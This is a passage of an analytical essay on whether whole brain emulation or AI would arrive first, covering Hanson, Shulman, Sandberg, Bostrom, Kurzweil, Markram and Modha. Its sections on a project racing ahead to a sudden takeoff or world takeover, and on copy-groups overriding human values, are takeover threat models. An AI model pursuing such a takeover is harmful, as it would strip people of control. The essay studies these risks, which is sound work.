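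In *Emulations Go Foom*, a November 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that engineers would easily cut the cost of a first emulation by several orders of magnitude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who shared the blog, saw a gap in the porting argument: nobody could make software a thousand times more efficient without understanding it. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. If he was right, engineers could remove details one at a time, checking whether the emulation still behaved sanely, and would need a theory only to cut the cost further.

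### Hanson's dates

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, Hanson guessed that copying the brain was the "best chance" of achieving human-level machine intelligence within a century. This ranks emulation above other methods without saying how likely it is to succeed in that time. If trends continued, he expected computers and brain scans to be fast and cheap enough in "a few decades", but he warned that models of every type of neuron part "may well take longer".

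He expected the models to come eventually because researchers had already made adequate models of some parts with modest effort, and he saw no reason why the others should be harder. He also pointed to recent simulations. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland had modelled some 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses of a rat's cortex by December 2006, and a Stockholm group had seen realistic behaviour in a model with 8 million neurons. Neither project had copied a particular animal's brain.

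The article gives only one calendar date, "around 2075", for a sudden speed-up in economic growth. Hanson called such a speed-up a singularity, and emulation was his candidate for causing the next one. The human population doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years after farming began. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years. Hanson counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so the next jump might already be overdue. But animal brains doubled in size sixteen times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era lasts for as many doublings, the jump would come around 2075.

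His rounded figures point to a later year, about 2098, after six more doublings of 15 years each. The method extrapolates from a handful of eras, the oldest of which Hanson described as very speculative, and uses no evidence about neuroscience or computers. Hanson also wrote on his blog that the printed article opened too boldly. The printed version said he expected a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whereas his last draft said only that one "may follow".

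In a comment under *Emulations Go Foom* that is evidently his, Hanson reported that most brain researchers he had met seemed to think emulation feasible within a century, though he did not say how many he had asked. Another commenter suspected that Hanson's view was an outlier among futurists and computer scientists. The publisher's description of *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's book about how a society of emulations would live, similarly puts the arrival of cheap emulations within perhaps a century.

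### Measuring the distance to AI

In their conclusion, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal that extrapolated technology might reach, whereas AI lacked "any clear metric" of how far it was from success. They could give figures for the number of synapses in a brain, the scan resolution required and the operations per second a model needs. A programmer in 2008 whose software played chess better than any human could not say whether it was halfway to human-level intelligence or a thousandth of the way.

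The poor record of AI forecasts gave people another reason to distrust them. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Sandberg (2010) estimated in *Why early singularities are softer* that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Hanson cited Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that its builders had been filling mostly by hand for 23 years. He thought it might one day contain enough knowledge to learn by reading, but did not expect this soon.

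Hanson also tried to estimate how far off human-level AI was by asking AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in twenty years. At the same pace, an answer of "a tenth of the way" implies another 180 years, and "a twentieth" implies another 380. According to a blog post, *The coming AI phase change* (2016), Hanson concluded that human-level AI was still a couple of centuries away. The same post put the median guess in polls of experts in the 2040s.

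Hanson's question has an advantage over asking researchers for a date, because they know their field's past better than its future. But the calculation assumes a steady pace, so it would not account for a new technique that advanced many subfields at once. It also conflicts with the claim that AI has no metric. The estimate of two centuries depends on researchers being able to tell that they have covered a tenth of the distance, and if they can, AI has a rough metric.

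### Workers that anyone can copy

People worried about AI cared whether emulation or AI would arrive first because an emulation, unlike a human expert, could be copied as quickly as a file. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, Hanson supposed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly the whole economy.

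Hanson expected the change to be abrupt because emulations would have roughly human abilities at most tasks. An ordinary machine replaces people in one job at a time. Emulations might be slightly too expensive for almost every job one year and slightly cheaper than people in a vast number of jobs soon afterwards. He thought that the world economy might then double every week to every month. (The past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times on which he based this would give three weeks to three months.)

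Hanson's 1994 essay gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer who is offered a loan to make a copy of herself. She agrees if the copy would earn enough to live on and repay the loan for its hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until wages for contract lawyers fall to the lowest level that any capable emulation will accept. A large fraction of contract lawyers might then be copies of one person. Lenders would look for people willing to work hard for little, so competition would also select the values of the new population. Hanson thought almost everyone could still gain, because total wealth would rise and people who owned stock or property would receive part of the increase.

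In 2010 Carl Shulman was working with the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His paper from that year, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could cooperate better than any human organisation, which might help solve global problems but might also allow them to override human values.

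### Could an emulation project pull far ahead?

*Emulations Go Foom* describes how a race to build the first emulation might go ("foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's power). Hanson supposed that dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. A successful group would probably lead its rivals by no more than about a year, because its success would attract enormous investment and its methods would leak. Emulations would then speed up the economy, and the leading project would get rich but could not take over the world.

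Shulman answered in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post on the same blog. A billion-dollar project might employ thousands of researchers. Once an emulation costs less to run than a researcher's salary, the project can copy its best engineers and run them at high speed, and only the supply of computers limits its progress. A government backing the project could give it much of the nation's server capacity, which Shulman thought would support many millions of emulated researchers. He expected governments to seize the technology from any private firm they knew had it. A firm that kept the technology secret could raise money by selling music, games and books over the internet.

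Shulman described the feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge s is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving the emulation's design. The hardware h is the quantity of computing available, which he held fixed in the short run. The efficiency e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Knowledge then grows at the rate:

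ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman did not solve the equation, whose solution depends on how efficiency (e) responds to knowledge (s). If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If e grows more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the last. If e grows faster than s, each doubling comes sooner, leading to an intelligence explosion, in which improvements speed up further improvements.

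Shulman claimed that diminishing returns might absorb the gains when hardware is scarce, but that abundant hardware would cause an explosion. The equation supports only part of this. For a fixed h, a project with ten times as much hardware would go through the same history in a tenth of the time, but the extra hardware could not turn a slowdown into an explosion. Still, a government that increased the project's hardware a thousandfold would compress ten years of progress into about four days, which rivals might find just as alarming. Shulman had no data on how e depends on s.

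He also treated researcher-years as interchangeable, which Sandberg gave a good reason to doubt in a 2010 post. Sandberg argued that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten, because researchers have to design experiments and wait for results. Fast emulations would shorten the thinking, but experiments on living tissue would take as long as before. Hanson's own reply, in the comments, was that owning the first cheap emulations would make a project rich, but that wealth alone does not give anyone an advantage in finding further improvements.

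### Why a late arrival might be more sudden

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument, which they attributed to Moravec and others, that human-level AI will exist before 2060. The argument is that computing power equal to the brain's will become cheap within several decades, and that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within about two decades. Sandberg gave a looser version in *Why early singularities are softer*, written the day after he and Shulman presented the work at a conference. In that version, the hardware becomes cheap by about 2040, human-level AI arrives within 30 years of that, and an intelligence explosion occurs by 2070.

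Sandberg found the hardware forecast plausible but the inference from hardware to software weak. Evidence from fields such as chess, text processing and computer vision showed that faster computers helped, but better software often brought larger jumps in performance. He and Shulman then asked what follows if software is the bottleneck. If the software is ready as soon as the hardware is, the first human-level AI will need one of the largest computers in existence, and nobody will be able to run many copies. Growth after that will be limited by how fast hardware improves. If the software takes decades longer, computers will have far more power than one AI requires. This surplus, which Shulman and Sandberg called a hardware overhang, would let the developers run many copies immediately.

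The roadmap's price trends show how large the surplus could become for emulation. Suppose that a project can afford the computing for exactly one emulation, but that the neuroscience it needs arrives twenty years later. At the commodity rate, the same money would then run about 1,300 copies, and at the supercomputer rate about 250,000. (Sandberg and Bostrom did not make this calculation.)

The roadmap had warned that a late scientific breakthrough might leave society little time to prepare, and Sandberg added that developers would have reasons to neglect safety. He therefore suggested accelerating work on scanning and neuroscience so that emulation would arrive while hardware was still scarce. Hanson had similarly argued in 1994 that delaying emulation would make the transition more sudden and more unequal. But Sandberg admitted that emulation might get "stuck on the neuroscience part" and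 come with its own hardware overhang. Critics of the strategy concentrated on a separate question, whether emulation research would also speed up AI.

### Whether one metric is enough

The claim that emulation's distance is measurable rests mostly on computing, which AI also requires. Shulman and Sandberg criticised arguments like Moravec's for drawing conclusions about software from hardware without evidence. The same objection applies to emulation, which is why the roadmap's dates are only lower limits.

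Scanning supports the measurability argument better, because engineers can work out the cost of imaging a given volume of tissue. But the largest cost can come from a part of the work that is harder to measure. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse's brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to check the software's tracing of the neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, at least 23 times as much. In 2008 nobody had a trend for the cost of that checking.

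The argument is weakest on models of neuron parts. Hanson reasoned that the remaining parts should be no harder to model than those researchers had already modelled. This inference is doubtful because researchers don't pick their subjects at random and tend to start with whatever is easiest to measure. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, for example, based their equations for nerve impulses on a squid nerve fibre because it was wide enough to hold an electrode. The roundworm gave another reason for doubt, since its wiring diagram had not been enough to build a working model.

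Measuring progress in modelling would have required a list of the parts that matter, a count of those with adequate models, and a record of how fast that count was rising. In 2008 researchers did not agree on the list because they did not agree on the level of detail required. The roadmap's sequence from worm to insect to mouse could have served as a measure of overall progress, but nobody had completed the first step, so there was no rate to extrapolate. Sandberg (2014) described emulation as far outside current capabilities and "possibly not even feasible in theory".

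Emulation had an advantage over AI in 2008 because its supporters could say what they needed to find out and how they would recognise success. This made research easier to plan, but it didn't show that emulation was closer, which would also require knowing how far away AI was. Hanson's claim that emulation would come first therefore depended on his estimate that AI was centuries away. He based that estimate on researchers' judgments of the distance to AI, for which, according to the roadmap, nobody had a clear measure.

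## The case that AI would come before emulation

Most people who disagreed with Hanson accepted that emulation was possible. They doubted that anyone could know AI was centuries away, and some argued that the work needed for emulation would help produce AI.

Yudkowsky, who had questioned Hanson's porting argument in 2008, was the best-known opponent. He, Hanson and colleagues later collected their posts from that year in a book that is mostly about how suddenly a machine intelligence could gain power. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute discussed timing in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), a chapter in an academic anthology. Nick Bostrom, who had written the roadmap with Sandberg, compared the possible routes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He did not claim to know which would succeed first, and much of the case that AI would come first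 rests on how little anyone knew about its difficulty.

### Minds that do not resemble brains

Engineers built aircraft without copying birds. If intelligence is like flight, programmers may be able to build an intelligent machine without knowing much about neurons. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote in one draft that the space of possible mind designs is vast, and that talking about "non-human intelligence" is like talking about "non-platypus animals", citing Yudkowsky (2008) among others. The human brain is one of those designs, and evolution had to build it from living cells.

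Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* (2011) lists emulation as one of four types of digital intelligence. Programmers write a transparent AI explicitly and largely understand it. An opaque AI works without its makers understanding how, perhaps because separate teams wrote its modules for different purposes. A hybrid combines any of these types, including emulation. For example, developers could copy part of a brain and write ordinary software for the rest, without waiting until they could copy the whole brain.

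An AI that leaves out the biology might also need much less computing. In a discussion under that draft, one commenter argued that emulation has to reproduce many fine details that a functionally equivalent program could omit, and that the hardware for such a program already existed in 2011. By the roadmap's figures, a level 3 model, which represents neurons by their average activity, needs about 10¹⁵ FLOPS, while a level 5 model needs about 1.2 × 10²¹ once the unit error is corrected. The same budget would buy enough computing for level 3 about 22 years sooner than for level 5 on the supercomputer trend, and 39 years sooner on the commodity trend. But nobody knew how to write a human-level AI, or whether it would need as little computing as a level 3 model.

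The comparison with aircraft shows that a machine can perform a natural function by other means, but not how long the machine will take to invent. Early aircraft builders could also tell at once whether a machine had left the ground, while AI researchers disagreed about how to recognise partial progress towards general intelligence.

One of Muehlhauser and Salamon's drafts offered a rough way to reason about the delay. They imagined that each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded AI as a field, somebody had tossed a coin that had some fixed but unknown chance p of landing on "AI". The chance of going 60 years without success is then:

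P(no AI in 60 years) = (1 − p)⁶⁰

If AI had a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance of waiting this long without it would be about 0.18%. If the yearly chance were 1%, it would be about 55%. The long wait is therefore strong evidence against a 10% yearly chance, but only weak evidence against 1%.

How soon to expect AI depends on which values of p, the yearly chance of success, seemed plausible before anyone tried. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, 60 years of failure leave an even chance of success within the next 61 years. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use instead, gives more weight to values near 0 and near 1, and leaves an even chance within about 180 years. Hanson's "a tenth of the way" in twenty years implies the same figure. The record of failure is compatible with both estimates, so it cannot show that emulation would come first. Muehlhauser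 and Salamon did not carry the calculation as far as these estimates.

### Every part of emulation, or any route to AI

Emulation can't arrive until scanning, interpretation and computing are all ready, whereas AI could arrive by whichever method works first. In *5 Ways the Superintelligence Revolution Might Happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom wrote that programmers might borrow principles from the brain, work out a design mathematically, or use large amounts of computing to search for one, for instance with genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution by varying programs and keeping the best.

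Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three emulation technologies has a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, independently of the others. Emulation needs all three, so its chance of arriving by then is 12.5%. Suppose also that each of the three AI methods has a 20% chance of working by 2050, again independently. AI needs only one of them, so its chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. AI would then be about four times as likely as emulation to arrive by 2050, although each AI method was less likely to succeed than each emulation technology.

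The calculation favours AI partly because it counts each AI method as a single step. A mathematical design might need a long chain of steps too, perhaps ten separate discoveries that nobody could list. The methods are also not independent, because one obstacle, such as machines' lack of common sense, could hold all of them back. Faster computers help with every stage of emulation, which raises the chance of the stages maturing together. The argument is sound within these limits, but it can't give a date without some estimate of how hard AI is, and Hanson's opponents had no better estimate than he did.

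By 2014 nobody had produced a working emulation of a roundworm or scanned a whole mouse brain in enough detail to trace its connections, so it was safe to rule out a human emulation within the next few years. Nobody could rule out AI with the same confidence, because it might depend on an idea that one research group could have at any time. Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, and he thought it could come much sooner or very much later.

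Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote in a draft that emulation might be "largely an 'engineering' problem" and therefore more predictable than other kinds of AI. A reader objected that this was true only of the latest date. If scaling up known technologies is enough, people can estimate when the scaling will be finished, but the earliest date is harder to estimate because somebody might find a faster way. The roadmap's dates don't provide a latest date, because they cover only computing power and give the earliest years when it could be sufficient.

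### From parts of a brain to neuromorphic AI

Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. Bostrom argued that attempts at emulation would probably "spill over" into it before they succeeded. In the Live Science article, he said researchers would reach neuromorphic AI first and might later make a crude emulation, with a recognisably human but distorted mind. They would be able to copy a person's beliefs, desires and personality only after that.

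The argument is that AI developers can use neuroscience at an earlier stage than emulators can, because they need less of it. To emulate a brain, researchers must correctly work out how every important type of neuron responds to its inputs and how its synapses change with experience. Someone building an AI can take one useful learning rule from this research, ignore the rest, and fill the gaps with ordinary software. They can judge the result by how well it performs, without comparing it to a living brain.

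Bostrom's examples of such principles were already familiar. The brain is a neural network, it learns partly through reinforcement (strengthening behaviour that leads to reward), and it processes sensory information in a hierarchy of stages. He thought a few more basic principles might be enough to build a neuromorphic AI, even though a full understanding of the brain was very far off.

Sandberg and Bostrom had already accepted the argument's premise in their roadmap, where they gave the usefulness of partial results as one reason to study emulation and included AI and pattern recognition among the applications. They also observed that networks of greatly simplified neurons could learn and recognise patterns on their own. They distinguished detailed knowledge of the brain from an understanding of why it works, but allowed that the first might lead to the second. If researchers reached that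 understanding while still collecting the details, programmers could use it to build an AI before anyone finished an emulation.

Hanson's own plan for making emulations cheaper strengthens the argument. He proposed removing unnecessary details one at a time, and the same procedure would work on an animal emulation. On the roadmap's trends, the computing for a mouse emulation becomes affordable 11 to 19 years before the computing for a human one. Researchers with a working mouse emulation could spend those years finding out which details its learning depended on, then build a larger network with only those details. This neuromorphic AI might arrive before the computing for a human emulation became affordable.

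The best reply to the spillover argument draws on Hanson's view that intelligent systems are extremely hard to design. The argument assumes that intelligence depends on a small number of general principles that partial knowledge of the brain would reveal, and only then would such knowledge lead quickly to AI. If the brain's abilities depend on a great many specialised parts, a programmer who learned how a tenth of them work would still have to invent the rest. Copying the brain was attractive in the first place because inventing those parts is so difficult.

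If this reply is right, researchers might learn from the mouse how mice learn, but not what else language or scientific reasoning requires. The reply also fits the record up to 2008. Artificial neural networks had used ideas from the brain for decades and could recognise patterns, but they had not come close to general intelligence.

The reply is weaker against a more modest version of the argument. AI developers could combine a few principles borrowed from neuroscience with mathematics, large amounts of data and faster computers, so neuroscientists might only have to supply what the other sources lacked. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft pointed out that researchers were beginning to build neural prostheses that performed some functions of the hippocampus and cerebellum in rats. This suggests that engineers can sometimes replace a part of the brain by reproducing what it does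 without copying its cells, though this is much easier for a small circuit than for a whole mind.

Hanson and Bostrom therefore disagreed about how much of human intelligence comes from general principles and how much from accumulated detail, which neither could measure. AI has since advanced much further than emulation. This counts against Hanson's ranking, but it doesn't by itself confirm the spillover argument that emulation research would be a cause of the advance.

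### Hurrying emulation for the sake of safety

Some people who worried about advanced AI wanted emulation to come first because they thought it would be safer. Salamon (2011) reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit found that the vast majority of participants thought emulation first would be safer. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) One of her reasons was that people already know a good deal about human psychology, so a project could choose in advance whom to emulate. Nobody has comparable experience with an artificial mind.

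Sandberg wanted faster progress on scanning and neuroscience for a different reason, so that emulation would arrive while hardware was still scarce. Spillover threatens both plans, because if work on emulation mostly produces neuromorphic AI, funding it may bring forward that AI instead of emulation.

The outcome would be worse than a waste of money if neuromorphic AI is especially dangerous. Bostrom thought it less desirable than AI that programmers derive from first principles. He compared it to copying a classmate's exam answers, which can earn marks without any understanding of the subject. Developers who copied the brain's methods might create a powerful system without knowing how it would behave. Muehlhauser and Salamon similarly feared that brain-inspired AIs and other opaque designs "may not have a clear 'slot'" where programmers could specify good goals.

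Whether to hurry emulation then depends on how good each outcome would be and how likely the effort is to miss its target. Let E, S and N be the values of a future in which the first human-level machine is an emulation, an AI designed from first principles, or a neuromorphic AI. Assume that E is the highest and N the lowest, and that without a special effort the designed AI would come first. If the effort leads to emulation with probability q and otherwise to neuromorphic AI, it is worthwhile only when:

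q > (S − N) / (E − N)

If the designed AI is halfway in value between the other two, emulation must be more likely than spillover. If it is nine-tenths as good as emulation on the same scale, q must exceed 90%. Bostrom thought that spillover would probably happen, which means a q below one half. On that view, hurrying emulation makes sense only for someone who thinks a designed AI would be nearly as bad as a neuromorphic one. (Bostrom did not put the argument in this form.)

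If neuromorphic AI would come first anyway, a push for emulation could hardly make the order of arrival worse, though it might leave less time to prepare. The ranking is also open to dispute. In his printed response to Muehlhauser and Salamon, reproduced in the post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, Hanson argues that their worry has little to do with machines, because older generations always face more powerful successors with different values when change speeds up. He calls the attempt to fix those values in advance "value totalitarianism", though he concedes that it deserves a place among possible responses. Anyone who agrees with him has less reason to fear neuromorphic AI in particular.

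It also matters which part of emulation research is funded. A commenter on the post *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, who admitted to knowing little about the field, guessed that some work in it would contribute little to neuromorphic AI. Scanning looks like the best candidate, because faster electron microscopes only produce images, which reveal no principles of learning until somebody interprets them. Research on how synapses change with experience is the most likely to help AI developers, but emulation requires it. Image interpretation falls in between, since software that can trace neurons through millions of images is itself AI. A funder who wanted to avoid spillover could pay for microscopes alone, but Sandberg had warned that emulation might get stuck on the neuroscience, and microscopes would not prevent that.

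### What conference participants expected

In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled attendees at a Future of Humanity Institute conference on machine intelligence about their expectations, and reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

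One question asked how similar the first such machine would be to the human brain, and told participants to circle the most likely of three options. Of the 35 people who returned forms, 32 answered it:

| Option on the form | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely close to biology (whole brain emulation, or "uploading") | 8 | 25% |
| Substantially inspired by biology | 12 | 37.5% |
| Completely artificial, related to the brain as planes are to birds | 12 | 37.5% |

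Three-quarters of those who answered expected something other than an emulation to come first. But 20 of the 32 expected the first machine to draw substantially on biology, so most did not expect pure engineering either. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the result can't be statistically distinguished from an even split. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.6, meaning that 32 people choosing at random would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time.

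The sample was also unrepresentative. Sandberg and Bostrom described it as self-selected, with parties of visitors who probably held similar views, and advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt". On average, participants rated their earlier interest in the subject close to "minor research focus". Philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and everyone else gave similar answers about the type of machine, but the groups were so small that only a very large difference would have shown up.

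Emulation mattered more to the participants as a warning sign. The form included a question about milestones that would lead them to expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Of the 24 answers that Sandberg and Bostrom printed, eight mentioned emulating or uploading a brain, usually that of an animal such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey. Another participant's milestone was agreement that people understood the brain's core algorithms, the kind of insight the spillover argument depends on.

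The form also included a question about whether Watson, an IBM computer, would beat the champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! the following month. The median participant gave it a 64.5% chance, and it won. One such forecast is little evidence of how well the group could judge events decades away. For human-level machine intelligence, the median participant gave a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

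Opinion on emulation varied much more between groups than within this one. Vincent Müller and Bostrom later surveyed several groups on which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 0% of the hundred most cited authors in AI and 46% of people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The question was about contributions, not which machine would come first, but the results suggest that support for emulation came largely from a community already interested in unusual routes to AI. The leading AI authors knew more about their own field but had no special knowledge of brain scanning, so their answers are better evidence about AI's prospects than about emulation's.

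### How the roadmap's dates travelled

Muehlhauser and Salamon used the roadmap's date for emulation to argue that some form of human-level machine intelligence was likely within a century. In an early draft, they wrote that if Moore's law continued, computers would be powerful enough to emulate a human brain as a spiking neural network by 2019, and at the level of metabolites and neurotransmitters by 2029. A reader replied that 2029 was right only for memory. The roadmap's processing table gave 2033 for the electrophysiology level and 2044 for the metabolome level.

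The mistake is easy to make because 2019 appears in both tables. In the storage table, it is the year when $1 million buys enough memory for levels 4 and 5. In the processing table, it is the earliest supercomputer date for level 4. Someone who checked only the first of the draft's two dates would have found it in either table. But an emulation needs both memory and processing speed, so the later of the two tables' dates applies. According to the roadmap's printed figures, the draft's date for level 6 was 15 years too early.

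The correction repeated an error in the roadmap. In the discussion under the *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, a commenter gave the dates as 2019, 2033 and 2044 for someone willing to buy a $1 million supercomputer. The commenter followed the heading of the roadmap's table, but that heading is mislabelled, and the dates fit a $100 million machine. For a $1 million budget, those dates are seven or eight years too early, and the draft's original date of 2029 was 23 years too early.

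Writers were also more likely to drop qualifications than dates. The commenter who quoted the processing dates kept the condition that hardware trends would have to continue, and added that all extrapolations so far ahead were "basically wild guesses". In another draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that emulation might well be a fairly straightforward engineering problem that would succeed "by 2070 if not 2030". Those years are close to two of the roadmap's dates for level 5 (2068 for $1 million on the commodity trend and 2030 for $1 billion on the supercomputer trend), but the roadmap's dates cover only the computing.

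## Earlier and later dates from brain simulators, futurists and neuroscientists

In the years around the roadmap, other people gave dates for an artificial brain that ranged from 2019 to thousands of years away. Much of the spread comes from what each person meant by an artificial brain. Some were predicting a machine as intelligent as a person, others a network with as many connections as a human brain, and others a model whose neurons behave like real ones. Few meant a working copy of one particular brain, as Sandberg and Bostrom did.

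### Kurzweil's 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known early dates in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists two of them. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge talking to it could not tell it from a person. He put the Singularity, his name for the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life, in 2045.

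Kurzweil's argument for 2045 is mostly about the falling price of computing. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, which is about what he estimated all living human brains perform together.

If the population is rounded up to ten billion, that total implies 10¹⁶ computations per second for each brain. Kurzweil said in an interview with Computerworld that this would be enough to emulate all the brain's regions. He also said he conservatively expected a "very accurate detailed simulation" of every region to exist by the late 2020s. He reasoned that data about the brain was doubling every year and that researchers could quickly turn data about a region into a mathematical model.

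Despite the word "emulate", this is closer to the top of the roadmap's scale, where the modeller works with whole regions or average activity. Kurzweil thought simulating every neuron was unnecessary. He argued in his book that a brain region is simpler in design than a neuron, so a modeller who understood what a region does could leave out most of the cells' machinery. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to do without that understanding.

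Kurzweil judged success by how the machine behaves. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long a functioning artificial brain would take, he answered that he had "consistently said 2029". He thought computers had already overtaken people at logical thinking, but that people still had an edge in emotional intelligence, such as being funny. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* gives 2045 as his date for uploading a person, which was a separate goal.

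Biologists objected more to the claim about reverse-engineering than to the claim about computers. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) describes an exchange that began when the biologist PZ Myers read a press summary of one of Kurzweil's talks. They disagreed about how complex the brain is, which matters a great deal because Kurzweil planned to describe each region with a compact model.

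### Two forecasts for 2019

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), directed the Blue Brain Project. In July 2009 he said at the TED Global conference in Oxford that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years". Fildes's BBC article, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, described the goal as a "detailed, functional" brain, which Markram wanted to use to find treatments for mental illness.

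At that point Blue Brain had a model of part of a rat's cortex. Fight Aging!'s *Bold Predictions on Artificial Brains* (2009) quotes the BBC as saying it had "tens of thousands" of neurons, each one different. Markram's team divided each neuron into hundreds of electrical compartments, which makes the model level 5 on the roadmap's scale. A human brain has at least a million times as many neurons as the model.

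The hologram was a joke, but it was about the only test of success that Markram offered. In a book excerpt, Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung called the lack of a well-defined criterion for success a potentially fatal flaw in Blue Brain. He argued that testing whether the model could pass for the real thing would work only once it was nearly finished, and until then nobody could tell whether the project was moving in the right direction.

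Four months after Markram's talk, Dharmendra Modha of IBM predicted in a post (Modha 2009, *Archives for 2009*) that a near real-time simulation on the scale of the human cortex might become possible in 2019, on a one-exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOPS) machine with four petabytes of memory. The post described his group's simulation of about a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has, on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors.

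IBM's largest simulation covered about 4.5% of the human cortex and ran 83 times slower than real time on a half-petaflop machine. Simulating the whole cortex would take about 22 times that speed, and doing so in real time would take another factor of 83, for a total of 0.9 exaflops. Modha then extrapolated the growth of the Top500 supercomputers ten years ahead. The roadmap has the same requirement and year for level 4, but it doesn't independently confirm his projection because Sandberg and Bostrom had extrapolated the same list.

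IBM's neurons were much simpler than Markram's. Each was a single compartment, with equations that imitate a neuron's firing without modelling the currents behind it. The team based the connections on statistics about mammalian cortex, not on the wiring of an actual cat. The connections could change strength, and waves of activity spread through the model in patterns that resembled recordings from real brains. Modha did not claim that the cat-scale simulation produced any behaviour, writing that it "does not chase the rat". He counted its size and the resemblance of its activity to brain recordings as successes.

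### The quarrel over the cat

Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and copied the letter to reporters. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him calling the announcement a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009) reports his scientific objection that IBM had used "point neurons", which have no branches, no detailed ion channels and "totally trivial synapses". He estimated that these left out 99.999% of the brain.

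Modha claimed only a "cat-scale" simulation, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected every journalist who said he had built a cat's brain. His project, SyNAPSE, was an effort by the American defence research agency DARPA to build brain-inspired electronics, and for that purpose a simple neuron was an advantage. The prize that IBM won for the simulation rewards achievements in high-performance computing, such as spreading a network of this kind evenly over 147,456 processors.

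*When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, published in Scientific American the following year, blurred the distinction between a cat brain and a cat-scale model by saying that Modha's team had "simulated a cat brain", though it also explained the difference between the two rivals' models. Both models lacked senses, muscles and structures such as the cerebellum, which helps to organise movement. Their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like cat behaviour. The article noted that both rivals gave the same date, 2019.

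Seung thought Markram's criticism of IBM also applied to Blue Brain, Markram's own project. Anyone could solve a huge number of equations and claim that the result was like a brain, so Blue Brain had to show why its equations were the right ones. Its neurons were more realistic than IBM's. But nobody had mapped the wiring of the cortex, so Markram's team placed synapses at random where the branches of two neurons touched, and experiments had already found violations of that rule. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, both projects were simulations.

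### Neuroscientists who expected a long wait

Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who had both worked with detailed simulations of the cortex, believed that a machine could in principle be conscious. But in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), they rejected copying the brain as a way to build one in the next few decades. They pointed out that there was still no working model of the roundworm, although biologists had mapped its roughly 6,000 chemical synapses.

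Koch and Tononi estimated that a human brain has a couple of hundred trillion synapses. They thought tracing them all was close to impossible and might not be useful, because the strengths of the connections change constantly. A simulation would have millions of parameters "whose values are only vaguely known". They preferred a form of neuromorphic AI that starts from a simplified, mammal-like architecture and lets it evolve.

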